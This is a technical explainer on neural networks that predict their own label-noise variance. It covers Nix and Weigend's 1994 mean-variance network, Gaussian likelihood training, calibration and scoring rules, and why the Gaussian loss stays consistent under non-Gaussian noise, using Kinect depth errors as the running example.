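# Predicting label noise with a neural network: variance outputs and the Gaussian assumption

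## Label noise and what it means to predict its size

Label noise is random error in the target values that a machine-learning model trains on. In regression, where the target is a number such as a price or a distance, an ordinary neural network returns only its best guess at the target for each input, with no indication of how far off that guess is likely to be. A network with a variance output also returns an estimate of how large the noise is for that input. David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed this design in 1994, with a training loss derived from the normal distribution. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied it to image tasks such as estimating depth. The normal distribution is a convenient assumption but often a wrong one, so it matters what the variance output still means when the noise has a different distribution.

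### A camera whose errors grow with distance

Microsoft's Kinect, a depth camera released in November 2010 as a game controller, is a good running example because its errors are well measured. It projects a pattern of infrared speckles onto the scene and calculates the distance to each surface from how far the speckles shift sideways in the view of a camera offset from the projector. A small error in measuring the shift causes a much larger error in distance for a far wall than for a near one.

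Khoshelham and Oude Elberink (2012), in *Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor Mapping Applications*, express this as a formula in which the typical size of the random depth error is proportional to the square of the distance. They pointed the sensor at a door from ten distances between 0.5 and 5 metres, fitted a plane to the readings at each distance, and computed how far 4,500 of them scattered around it. The scatter also grew with the square of the distance, reaching about 4 centimetres at 5 metres. With their calibration constants, the formula gives roughly 1.4 millimetres at 1 metre, 13 at 3 metres and 36 at 5 metres.

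Now suppose someone trains a network to estimate depth from an ordinary colour photograph, using Kinect readings as the labels. Write $x$ for the input (the photograph) and $y$ for the label (the reading), and assume that the photograph makes the distance fairly plain. Over many imagined repeats with the same $x$, the readings have an average and a spread:

$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x], \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2 \mid x\big].$$

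The labels for an input $x$ have a conditional mean $\mu(x)$ and a conditional variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The square root of the variance, $\sigma(x)$, is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the label. Each label is $y = \mu(x) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero. Predicting the size of the noise means estimating $\sigma(x)$.

Label noise is not always the result of a mistake. Two houses with identical entries in a database can sell for different prices, and the difference counts as noise because the database has no column that explains it. *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric data whose labels are hard to measure, uses one noise term to cover natural variability, measurement error and the limits of the model.

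A consistent error, by contrast, does not count as label noise. In *Evaluation Protocols and Validation for Cameras in Indoor Healthcare Monitoring*, Dadashzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four current depth cameras and distinguished bias, the gap between the true distance and the average reading, from precision, the standard deviation of the readings. A camera that always reads 15 millimetres off shifts $\mu(x)$ but does not change $\sigma(x)$. A network trained on that camera's labels will reproduce the 15 millimetre error, and even a good variance output will not reveal it.

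The Kinect's noise is heteroscedastic, meaning that its size depends on the input. Homoscedastic noise has the same size everywhere. Of the four cameras that Dadashzadeh and colleagues tested, the Femto Bolt comes close to this, with a small and nearly constant scatter in its readings from 1 metre to 5. Another, the OAK-D Pro, had a standard deviation of more than a metre at a distance of 5 metres in normal room light, and about a third of that in near darkness, so noise can depend on lighting as well as distance. House prices show a similar pattern. In data on California house values, *Covariate-dependent Nonparametric g-modeling for regression via infinite Mixture-of-Expertizing class* (2026) reports larger predicted standard deviations in the expensive coastal cities, where the model's predictions are also too low.

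### Two kinds of uncertainty

A single Kinect reading at 5 metres is off by about 36 millimetres. Averaging a thousand independent readings of the same spot reduces the error to about 1 millimetre, but each new reading will still be off by about 36. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right model, which more data can reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin and a word. Nobody can say whether a fair coin will land heads or tails. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary. For the depth network, the scatter of readings from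 a far wall is aleatoric. If all the training photographs show offices, its uncertainty about the depth of staircases is epistemic, and training on photographs of staircases would reduce it.

The names are older than their use in machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces them to a distinction in probability theory between probability as the stable frequency of an event and probability as a degree of belief. The words "of the same kind" in the definition matter because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, an extra input feature can turn irreducible uncertainty into uncertainty the model can resolve. For example, two classes that overlap when described by one feature may separate cleanly when described by two. Similarly, adding the condition of the roof to a house-price model's inputs reduces the noise, though the houses are the same. Aleatoric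 uncertainty therefore depends on the choice of inputs. Researchers disagree about whether a trained network's outputs really keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

### Squared error as a Gaussian likelihood

So far $\sigma(x)$ is only a spread, with no claim about the shape of the noise. To train a network on it, the usual step is to assume a shape, and the usual shape is the normal or Gaussian distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Its density at a value $y$ is

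$$p(y \mid \mu, \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A normal distribution is fully described by two numbers, its mean and variance, which is much of its appeal. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025), on how radio signals weaken on their way to a receiver, gives the common justification for assuming one, that the sum of many small independent errors tends toward a normal distribution. This argument is fair where no single cause dominates. It is weaker for the Kinect depth camera, which stores its measurements in coarse steps. At 5 metres, neighbouring steps are about 7 centimetres apart, so Khoshelham and Oude Elberink saw a flat door split into several separate layers of points rather than the smooth spread of a normal distribution.

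The likelihood of a model is the probability density that it assigns to the labels that actually occurred, taken as a function of the model's parameters. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make it as large as possible. For independent labels the likelihood is a product of many small factors, so in practice people take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flip the sign so that lower is better. The result is the negative log-likelihood. For $N$ labels with predicted means $\mu_i$ and one shared variance $\sigma^2$, the normal density gives

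$$-\log L = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\mu_i)^2 + \frac{N}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{N}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The network's weights affect this expression only through the $\mu_i$, which appear only in the first term. So for any positive $\sigma^2$, the weights that minimise the expression are those that minimise $\sum_i (y_i-\mu_i)^2$. Minimising squared error is therefore maximum likelihood under Gaussian noise of constant variance. In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) list mean squared error among the losses that maximise a log-likelihood for some assumed distribution.

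Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero also gives the best constant variance, which is the average squared residual. A residual is the observed label minus the predicted mean, so anyone who has trained a network with squared error can compute this variance without further training.

Squared error can also be justified without assuming Gaussian noise. For any noise with a finite variance, the expected squared error of a guess $m$ at input $x$ is $\sigma^2(x) + (\mu(x)-m)^2$, which is smallest at $m=\mu(x)$. With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimizing squared error therefore finds the conditional mean whatever the shape of the noise. The Gaussian assumption adds the claim that a single $\sigma^2$ holds for every input. The Kinect data violate this claim as well as the assumption about shape. When the variance differs from input to input, the terms that contain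 it no longer drop out of the negative log-likelihood, and the result is the Gaussian loss used to train a variance output.

### Coverage and calibration

A normal distribution puts 68.3% of its values within one standard deviation of the mean and 95.4% within two. A predicted mean and standard deviation therefore imply an interval and the share of labels expected to fall inside it. Coverage is the observed share of labels inside a stated interval, and calibration is agreement between a model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

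The Kinect example shows how a constant variance affects coverage. If there are equal numbers of readings at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, the noise is normal with the standard deviations from the formula, and the network predicts every mean exactly, then the average squared residual corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20 millimetres. The two-standard-deviation interval, plus or minus 40 millimetres, should hold 95.4% of the readings. Over the whole set it holds about 93%, which is close. But it holds practically all the readings at 1 and 2 metres, where it is many times too wide, and only 74% at 5 metres.

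Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this as the difference between marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs, and conditional coverage, which has to hold at each input separately. A robot about to reach for something 5 metres away needs conditional coverage. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) shows the same pattern in a simulation with 1,000 points. The model with one variance had intervals of nearly constant width, too wide where the noise was low and too narrow where it was high. A model with input-dependent variance adapted the width of its intervals and was better calibrated, though its predicted mean was hardly any better. Input-dependent variance does not guarantee correct coverage, since with 5,000 points the intervals of both models covered too few labels.

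Calibration is also too easy to achieve to be the only goal. A weather forecaster who issues the historical distribution of 4 July temperatures as the forecast for that day every year, ignoring current conditions, will be calibrated. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use nearly this example in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, and they also ask for sharpness, meaning predicted distributions as narrow as calibration allows.

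### Scoring a predicted distribution

Comparing two models that predict distributions requires a single score that rewards both calibration and sharpness and is hard to game. A score is proper if, whatever distribution the labels follow, no other forecast scores better on average than that distribution itself. It is strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse.

A scoring rule can seem sensible and still fail this test. One criterion that statisticians have used to choose between models adds the squared error to the predicted variance, to penalise both mistakes and vagueness. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is improper. A forecaster gets the best score by always stating a variance of zero, because the stated variance only adds to the penalty.

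Two strictly proper scores are in wide use. The logarithmic score is the negative log-likelihood of the label under the predicted distribution, $-\log p(y)$. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that minimising it is the same thing as maximum likelihood, so here the training loss and the test score coincide. The other is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It compares the predicted cumulative distribution $F$, which gives for each value $t$ the probability that the label is at most $t$, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the label that occurred:

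$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le t\}\big)^2\,dt.$$

For a normal prediction the integral has a closed form. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, and with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal,

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left(z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right).$$

CRPS has the same units as the label and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value, so it can be used to compare networks with and without a variance output. The logarithmic score depends on the choice of units. Switching from millimetres to metres lowers every value by 6.9, so only differences between models are meaningful.

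The two scores punish different faults. Take readings at 5 metres whose noise is normal with a standard deviation of 36 millimetres, and three models that all predict the right mean but disagree about the spread. Their average scores over many readings (lower is better, with distances in millimetres) are these:

| Predicted standard deviation | Negative log-likelihood | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 mm, ten times too small | 52.2 | 26.8 mm |
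| 36 mm, correct | 5.0 | 20.3 mm |
| 360 mm, ten times too large | 6.8 | 85.6 mm |

Both scores are strictly proper, so both pick the correct model. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more than excessive caution, because it divides the squared residual by the predicted variance. CRPS grows only in proportion to a large error, so it penalizes the overconfident model lightly and the vague one heavily. When all the candidate models are somewhat wrong, as is usual, the two scores can rank them differently.

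### Nobody labels the noise

All of this requires an estimate of $\sigma(x)$, which we can get most directly by measuring the same thing repeatedly. Dadashzadeh and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of one flat target for every combination of camera, distance and lighting. Training sets rarely contain such repeated measurements. A photograph comes with one reading per pixel, and a house sale gives one price.

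A single residual gives very little information about the spread it came from. At 5 metres, the Kinect's standard deviation is 36 millimetres, so if its readings are normally distributed, about one in nine lands within 5 millimetres of the mean and looks as if it came from a far better sensor. A large residual is also ambiguous, since either a noisy label or a poor prediction by the network may have caused it.

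Yet networks do learn the noise level from such data. Kendall and Gal stress that their method needs only the ordinary regression targets, not "uncertainty labels". *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference in Fusion* (2026) trains a network to predict a noise level for every channel of a plasma spectrum, also without labels for the noise. How can a network learn the noise level when no label gives its true value?

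## 1994: Nix and Weigend add a second output for the variance

When a network predicts the mean, its squared residuals on the training labels contain information about the noise. In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, Nix and Weigend gave a network a second output unit for the variance and trained both outputs with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The training data include no targets for the variance, but Nix and Weigend explain that maximising the likelihood in effect creates them.

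### The squared residual as the missing target

At a given input, let $m$ be the predicted mean, $v$ the predicted variance and $r = y - m$ the residual. The negative logarithm of the normal density, leaving out the constant $\tfrac12\log 2\pi$, is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log v + \frac{r^2}{v}\right].$$

This is the Gaussian loss for one label, and the total loss is the sum over all labels. A larger $v$ makes $r^2/v$ smaller but increases $\log v$. Without the $\log v$ term, a network could push the loss toward zero by predicting a huge variance everywhere.

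Suppose the residual stays fixed and only $v$ can change. The derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{v} - \frac{r^2}{v^2}\right] = \frac{v - r^2}{2v^2},$$

which is negative while $v$ is below $r^2$ and positive once $v$ is above it. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at $v = r^2$. For one label taken alone, the best variance to predict is the squared residual. The curve around that minimum is lopsided. A predicted standard deviation half the size of the residual costs 0.81 more than the minimum, while one twice its size costs only 0.32 more.

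One squared residual is a terrible estimate of a variance, as the Kinect readings showed. The estimate becomes sensible because the network has to give similar answers for similar inputs. Take three photographs of walls 5 metres away, so alike that the network gives them the same outputs, with residuals of 10, −50 and 35 millimetres. Their combined loss is

$$\frac{3}{2}\left[\log v + \frac{1}{v}\cdot\frac{10^2+50^2+35^2}{3}\right],$$

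which has the same form as before, with the average squared residual in place of $r^2$. The best $v$ is now 1,275 square millimetres, a standard deviation of about 36 millimetres. With many such photographs, the average approaches the expected squared residual, $\sigma^2(x) + (\mu(x)-m(x))^2$, and if the predicted mean is right this is exactly the noise variance.

The network learns the noise level by averaging squared residuals over neighbouring inputs, so the method depends on the noise level changing smoothly from one input to the next. It also depends on the network not being flexible enough to fit each training photograph separately, because it would then copy each photograph's squared residual instead of averaging.

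Boyd and White (1994), in *Estimating data dispersion using neural networks*, also had a network learn the conditional variance "without explicit targets", by requiring it to approximate a conditional probability density. They applied a general scheme for statistical estimation that White had developed earlier, and stated that under reasonable assumptions it gives an information-theoretically optimal estimate of the spread. They tried it on one simple problem and called the results promising. Nix and Weigend gave a full account of how to build and train their network, and their version became the standard one. According to *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), current methods generally still follow their approach and modify the training.

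### How the predicted variance changes the fit of the mean

Training by gradient descent changes each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The step depends on the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two outputs. For the mean,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m} = -\frac{r}{v}.$$

Ordinary squared error, $\tfrac12 r^2$, has the derivative $-r$. The derivative here differs only by the factor $1/v$, which acts as a separate learning rate for each training point. Nix and Weigend describe this as weighted regression, since the network concentrates on points where it can get small errors and gives less weight to those where it predicts large ones. For the Kinect, the standard deviation is 25 times as large at 5 metres as at 1 metre, so the variance is 625 times as large. With correct variances, a residual of a given size therefore produces a gradient on the predicted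 mean that is 625 times as large at 1 metre as at 5.

Weights this unequal are good statistical practice. Suppose two instruments measure the same length, one with a standard deviation of 1.4 millimetres and the other with 36. Their plain average has a typical error of about 18 millimetres, much worse than the good instrument alone. Weighting each reading by one over its variance reduces the error to just under 1.4 millimetres. Equal weighting does similar harm in a network, because outliers from the noisy inputs draw capacity away from the inputs that the network could fit well.

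For the variance, it is easiest to work with $\log v$, because that is the quantity the network computes internally:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \log v} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{v}\right) = -\frac{r^2 - v}{2v}.$$

The step moves the predicted variance toward the squared residual. Nix and Weigend point out that this amounts to training a separate regression network whose targets are the squared residuals. The step also contains the factor $1/v$.

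### A hidden layer for the variance

A variance has to be positive, and an ordinary linear output unit can return any number. Nix and Weigend solve this with an exponential activation function:

$$v(x) = \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\,h_k(x) + \beta\Big),$$

where the $h_k(x)$ are the values of the hidden units that feed the variance unit, the $w_k$ are weights and $\beta$ is a constant offset. The weighted sum inside the brackets is the log of the variance. Adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the variance by a fixed factor, which suits a quantity that can range over several orders of magnitude.

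In Nix and Weigend's network, one layer of hidden units feeds the mean output. The variance output has its own hidden layer, which receives both the raw input and the mean's hidden units. If the variance output were connected directly to the mean's hidden units, it could only compute the exponential of a weighted sum of features specialised for predicting the mean. In their experience, that gave worse results.

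Jordahn and colleagues construct data with two input features, where the mean depends only on the first feature and the size of the noise only on the second. Predicting the mean requires no information about the second feature, so a network trained to do that might not keep any in its hidden layer. A variance unit that relied on that layer would then be unable to predict the size of the noise.

At the other extreme, the two outputs have separate hidden units with no connection between them. Nix and Weigend say that this is right when the mean and the variance are determined by entirely different factors. They judged that both of their examples fall between the two extremes, so they chose the mixed layout.

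Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, draw the original design as two sub-networks that share only the input, which is simpler than the layout in the 1994 paper. They add that people today typically attach one more output node to the network that predicts the mean instead. Nix and Weigend found a similar arrangement inferior, but their objection is weaker if both outputs train together from the start, because the shared hidden units can then adapt to both tasks.

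### Training in three phases

The weighting by $1/v$ helps only if $v$ reflects the noise. Early in training, $v$ mostly reflects how badly the network still predicts the mean. If the depth network at first predicts 2 metres for every photograph, its residuals are perhaps 10 millimetres for walls that really are 2 metres away and 3,000 millimetres for walls at 5 metres. Once the variance output has caught up with the squared residuals, so that $v = r^2$, the pull on the mean is $r/v = 1/r$. The photographs of far walls, which most need correcting, then pull on the mean 300 times less than those of near walls, whereas under squared error they would pull 300 times more.

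Nix and Weigend report that if the weighting has much influence early on, training frequently ends in a local minimum, a solution that no small change to the network's weights improves, although much better solutions exist. The network predicts low noise for points that happen to start with low errors, so they count too much in training. It predicts high noise for points that start with high errors, so its predictions for them hardly improve. To avoid this, Nix and Weigend split training into three phases.

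In Phase I the network learns only the mean. Nix and Weigend randomly split the data into two equal halves, A and B, and train on A with plain squared error, as if the noise were the same everywhere. After every pass through A they check the squared error on B, and they keep the network from the pass where that error is lowest. This is early stopping, a common way to limit overfitting, which happens when a network fits the accidental noise in its training labels as well as the underlying pattern.

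In Phase II, Nix and Weigend attach the extra hidden layer and the variance unit, freeze every weight from Phase I, and train the new part to predict the squared residuals. They initialize the offset $\beta$ to the logarithm of the mean squared error on B, so that training starts from the best constant variance for that half.

In this phase the two halves also swap roles, so the variance unit trains on B and A is used only to decide when to stop. The mean has already been fitted to the labels in A, including some of their noise, so its residuals there are smaller than they will be on new data. A variance unit trained on those residuals could seriously underestimate the noise. The residuals in B better represent the mean's errors on new data because the mean was not fitted to B's labels.

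Phase III unfreezes all the weights and minimises the full Gaussian loss for both outputs together. By now the predicted mean is reasonable and the predicted variance gives some information about the noise, so the loss can usefully weight each squared error by the inverse of the predicted variance. Nix and Weigend split the data into two new random halves, A′ and B′, train on A′ and stop when the loss on B′ is lowest.

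This last step gives up part of the swap's protection, because both outputs train on the same labels again and B′ consists of points that had already helped to train either the mean or the variance. Whether that matters depends on how much data there is for the size of the network. Nix and Weigend also did not compare the three phases with training everything at once, so they gave no experimental evidence for their warning about local minima. Sluijterman and colleagues noticed the missing comparison and tested the mean-first start, which in their experiments removed most of the instability that others had reported since 1994.

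### A test with known noise

To see whether the method recovers the truth, Nix and Weigend made up a problem in which they knew it. The input $x$ is a single number between 0 and $\pi/2$, the mean is $\sin 3x \,\sin 5x$, and the noise is normal with variance

$$\sigma^2(x) = 0.02 + 0.25\,(1-\sin 5x)^2.$$

The standard deviation of the noise varies sevenfold, from 0.14 to 1.01, while the mean stays between −1 and 1. The mean and the variance both contain $\sin 5x$, so the two parts of the network can share some of their computation.

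The network had 10 hidden units for the mean and 10 more for the variance. Nix and Weigend trained it on 1,000 points and measured its performance on 100,000 new ones. They report the squared error divided by the overall variance of the labels, so a network that always predicted the average label would score 1. The table shows results on the new points. The Gaussian loss includes the constant $\tfrac12\log 2\pi$.

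| Model | Normalised squared error | Average Gaussian loss |
|---|---|---|
| After Phase I (mean only, one variance) | 0.593 | 0.882 |
| After Phase II (variance added) | 0.593 | 0.566 |
| After Phase III (both trained together) | 0.570 | 0.462 |
| True mean and true variance | 0.563 | 0.441 |

Even the true function scores 0.563, because noise makes up more than half of the variation in the labels and no model can predict it. The fall from 0.593 to 0.570 therefore removes about three quarters of the avoidable error. The squared error cannot change in Phase II, since the weights for the mean are frozen, but the loss drops sharply because the model now has a different variance for each input. Phase III then improves the predicted mean. As expected from the weighting, the gain is mainly where the noise is low, at $x$ below roughly 0.6, and the predictions become slightly worse where it is high.

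Joint training made only small adjustments. The authors used a learning rate of 0.01 in the first two phases and 0.0001 in the third.

The predicted standard deviations were close to correct. On the new points, 67.0% of the labels fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact normal distribution. These percentages are averages over all the new points, so they can hide errors at particular inputs. The loss is better evidence against such errors, since it is within 0.021 of the loss that the true mean and variance achieve.

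Nix and Weigend also measured the correlation between the predicted standard deviation at each point and the size of the actual error there. It was 0.548, close to the 0.584 obtained with the true standard deviation. Even the true standard deviation does not correlate more strongly because the size of a single error is largely a matter of chance.

This is convincing evidence that the optimisation works, but the test conditions are very favourable, with one input, plenty of data for the size of the network, and noise that follows the distribution the loss assumes.

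### The laser series

Their second test used real data, a recording of a laser's fluctuating intensity. It was one of several series that the Santa Fe Time Series Prediction and Analysis Competition asked entrants to continue in the early 1990s. Entrants received 1,000 readings, given as whole numbers from 0 to 255 (Smith, 1993, *Does a Meeting in Santa Fe Imply Chaos?*). The intensity oscillates with growing strength, suddenly collapses, and begins to grow again. The 1,000 readings contain only two collapses, so a model has very few examples to learn from. Smith also found that the errors of his own prediction method varied strongly with the laser's state, and remarked that this variation could be used to estimate the expected error of a given prediction. A network with a variance output learns to produce such an estimate during training.

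Nix and Weigend picked this series because they knew its noise. The readings are precise apart from rounding to whole numbers, which shifts each one by at most 0.5 and does so about equally at every intensity. If the variance output predicts a standard deviation of several units somewhere, rounding cannot explain it, so the network must be predicting the mean badly there. The test therefore uses the predicted variance to find where the model is wrong. They did not let the variance fall below 0.25, the square of the maximum rounding error, because a smaller estimate would be meaningless.

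The network predicted the next reading from the previous 25. Nix and Weigend used 12 hidden units for the mean and 30 for the variance, because they did not know how complicated the variance would be. They increased the number of training patterns to 31,200 by interpolating 32 values for each original one, a trick from another entrant in the competition. They evaluated the network on around 24,000 later readings from the same laser.

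The weighting again improved predictions on new data and made them slightly worse on the training data. Between Phase I and Phase III, the normalised squared error fell about 11% on the evaluation data, from 0.0156 to 0.0139, and rose from 0.00125 to 0.00132 on the training data. The average Gaussian loss on the evaluation data fell from 7.21 to 5.63 when the variance output was added, and then to 5.56.

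The predicted standard deviations ranged from the minimum of 0.5 to about 6.9 intensity units. They were largest when the current reading was high, near the edge of the range of states the laser visits, and around sudden changes in the strength of the oscillation. These are plausible places for a model to fail when its training data include only two collapses. A companion report, *Predictions with Confidence Intervals (Local Error Bars)* (1994), extended the error bars to iterated forecasts, in which the network predicts many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, and gave the best result up to then on the competition's exact task.

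Coverage on the evaluation data was much worse than in the synthetic test. On the training data, 69.4% of errors were within one predicted standard deviation and 94.9% within two, close to the shares expected from a normal distribution. On the evaluation data the shares fell to 63.1% and 88.0%, so the two-standard-deviation interval missed about one label in eight instead of the expected one in 22. The correlation between predicted and actual error sizes also dropped, from 0.557 to 0.366.

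Nix and Weigend say they knew the errors were not Gaussian, and they link the poor coverage to this. That is probably only part of the explanation. The normalised squared error was more than ten times as large on the evaluation data as on the training data, so the variance output had learned from residuals that were far too small. Interpolation may have made this worse. Patterns that lie between the same two readings are nearly identical, so if a random split puts some in A and others in B, B no longer provides the fresh residuals that the swap was meant to provide.

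Predicted standard deviations that were all too small by the same factor would not fully explain the coverage either. If the errors were normal, 63.1% coverage within one standard deviation would then go with about 93% within two, but the observed figure was 88.0%, so there were more large misses than expected. Either the errors were heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than in a normal distribution of the same variance, or the predicted variance was far too small at some inputs and about right at others. Coverage figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

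### Noise, misfit and the choice of distribution

The variance output learns the average squared residual, which includes the squared error of the predicted mean as well as the noise variance, as Nix and Weigend acknowledge. The laser example relies on this property, but elsewhere it is a drawback. Nix and Weigend could separate the two parts for the laser because they knew the rounding error in advance. With house prices, nobody knows the noise beforehand, so a predicted standard deviation of 50,000 dollars might mean that prices really vary that much or that the model is too crude for that type of house. Jordahn and colleagues likewise write that the variance absorbs all of the remaining error, which is then treated as aleatoric uncertainty.

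The sum gives an accurate error bar around a prediction, since the prediction's error includes both parts. Deciding whether to buy a better sensor or train a better model requires knowing each part separately.

Nix and Weigend emphasise that their method works with any single-peaked distribution that a few parameters can describe, not only the Gaussian. Each further property to be estimated needs another output unit. They assume a shape because estimating an arbitrary distribution at each input takes a great deal of data. In *Mixture Density Networks* (1994), Christopher Bishop accepted this need for data and combined several distributions so that a network could represent noise with more than one peak. Nix and Weigend demonstrated only the Gaussian case, and their treatment of the laser errors shows that they did not regard the assumption as harmless.

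They also mention an extension to networks with several outputs. The errors may then be correlated, so that a network that overestimates one quantity tends to overestimate another, and a full covariance matrix replaces the single variance. Williams (1995) developed this extension in *Using Neural Networks to Model Conditional Multivariate Densities*, letting the correlations change with the input.

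### Why the fitted variance comes out too small

The swap between halves A and B guards against an old problem in statistics, and Bishop and Qazaz, in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, took it up in 1996 with a different remedy. They begin with a case that has no inputs at all. Someone draws $N$ numbers from a normal distribution and estimates its mean and variance by maximum likelihood. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared deviations from the average of the sample. Apart from constants, the negative log-likelihood at the fitted mean is

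$$\frac{N}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{S}{2\sigma^2},$$

and the variance that minimises it is $S/N$. On average over many samples, this equals the true variance multiplied by $(N-1)/N$. It is too small because the average of the sample lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. In other words, the fitted mean has fitted some of the noise.

With a hundred numbers the shortfall is only 1%, but a regression model fits many more parameters than one. For a linear model with $p$ weights, constant noise and no penalty on the weights, the factor becomes $(N-p)/N$, so a model with half as many weights as data points estimates half of the true variance. The problem can be even worse when the variance depends on the input. If the predicted mean passes exactly through a label, then $r=0$ and the loss for that point is just $\tfrac12\log v$, which goes to minus infinity as $v$ goes to zero,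 so the likelihood has no maximum.

Bishop and Qazaz avoid the bias by not committing to one fitted mean when they estimate the variance. In the simple case, they average the likelihood over all possible values of the mean, which multiplies it by a factor proportional to $\sigma$. The expression to minimise becomes

$$\frac{N-1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{S}{2\sigma^2},$$

with its minimum at $S/(N-1)$, which is correct on average. This is a Bayesian approach, in which unknown parameters have probability distributions and one averages over them where possible.

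They then apply the idea to regression with two models, one for the mean and one for the inverse of the variance. The mean is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, and the inverse variance is the exponential of another such sum. They chose these forms so that they could average over the weights of the mean exactly. The resulting loss adds two terms to the usual one. The first penalizes large weights, and the second grows as the predicted variances shrink, which helps keep them from collapsing. To fit the models, an outer search adjusts the variance weights, and the method solves for the best mean at each setting the search tries.

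They generated 100 separate data sets of 10 points each from a sine curve, with a noise variance that depends on the square of the input. They fitted the Bayesian and maximum likelihood methods to each set and tested them on the other 99. The model for the mean had five weights for those 10 points, so the bias should be severe, and maximum likelihood did systematically underestimate the noise. The average log-likelihood per test point, where higher is better, was −1.38 for the Bayesian method and −17.1 for maximum likelihood. The maximum likelihood average excludes the most extreme failures, in which the curve ran so close to a training label that the predicted variance almost vanished.

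The data sets had ten points each to make the bias visible, and the size of that gap is little guide to larger problems. In the synthetic test with 1,000 points, coverage on new data was only slightly below the ideal. The mathematics is also hard to apply to an ordinary neural network, where the hidden units change during training and the average over weights no longer has an exact solution.

Keeping some data aside is much easier, and this remedy spread. In *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, Heskes (1996) estimated the variance from residuals on validation data instead of training data. Thirty years later, Jordahn and colleagues trained far larger networks, which can fit every training label exactly, and found that the predicted variances shrank almost to zero without held-out data. They fit the variance on data not used to fit the mean, and cite Nix and Weigend for the argument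 for doing so.

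## What the Gaussian loss gets right and wrong when the noise is not Gaussian

Machine-learning papers usually introduce the Gaussian loss by assuming that the labels are normally distributed around the true mean. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) calls this "the common assumption". But the mean and variance outputs can still be meaningful when the noise has another shape, as econometricians had shown four decades before Nix and Weigend.

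With enough data and a flexible enough network, the Gaussian loss gives the correct mean and variance for any noise with a finite variance. Intervals computed from them by assuming Gaussian noise can still be wrong, however much data there is. The estimates also vary from one training set to the next. This variation shrinks as the data grow, but it can shrink very slowly when the noise is heavy-tailed.

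### An old result from econometrics

Maximising a Gaussian likelihood gives consistent estimates even if the data are not Gaussian, provided that the formulas for the mean and the variance are right. An estimate is consistent if it converges on the true value as the amount of data grows. Holly, Monfort and Rockinger (2008), in *Fourth Order Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, trace this result to Hood and Koopmans, who showed it in 1953 and coined the name "quasi" maximum likelihood for fitting with a likelihood whose assumed noise shape may be wrong.

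White showed in 1982 that when the assumed likelihood is wrong, maximum-likelihood estimates still converge, but to the member of the assumed family that gives the data the highest average log-likelihood. In general, that member may not have the right mean or variance. In the normal family it has both, even when the data aren't normal.

*Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation and inference in dynamic models with time-varying covariances* (Bollerslev and Wooldridge, 1992) extended the result to series whose mean and variance depend on the past, such as stock returns, where turbulent days tend to cluster. It also gave formulas for standard errors that remain valid without normality. In the paper's simulations, the large-sample theory also held in finite samples.

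### Why the shape drops out

Take one input $x$, with true mean $\mu$ and true variance $\sigma^2$, and let a network predict $m$ and $v$. In the Gaussian loss, $\tfrac12[\log v + r^2/v]$, the noise enters only through the squared residual $r^2$, which averages $\sigma^2 + (\mu-m)^2$. The expected loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \frac12\left[\log v + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-m)^2}{v}\right].$$

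For any positive $v$, the expected loss is smallest at $m=\mu$. Substituting this value leaves $\tfrac12[\log v + \sigma^2/v]$, whose derivative, $\tfrac12[1/v - \sigma^2/v^2]$, is zero only at $v=\sigma^2$. These steps assume that the noise has finite, nonzero variance, but they don't depend on its shape.

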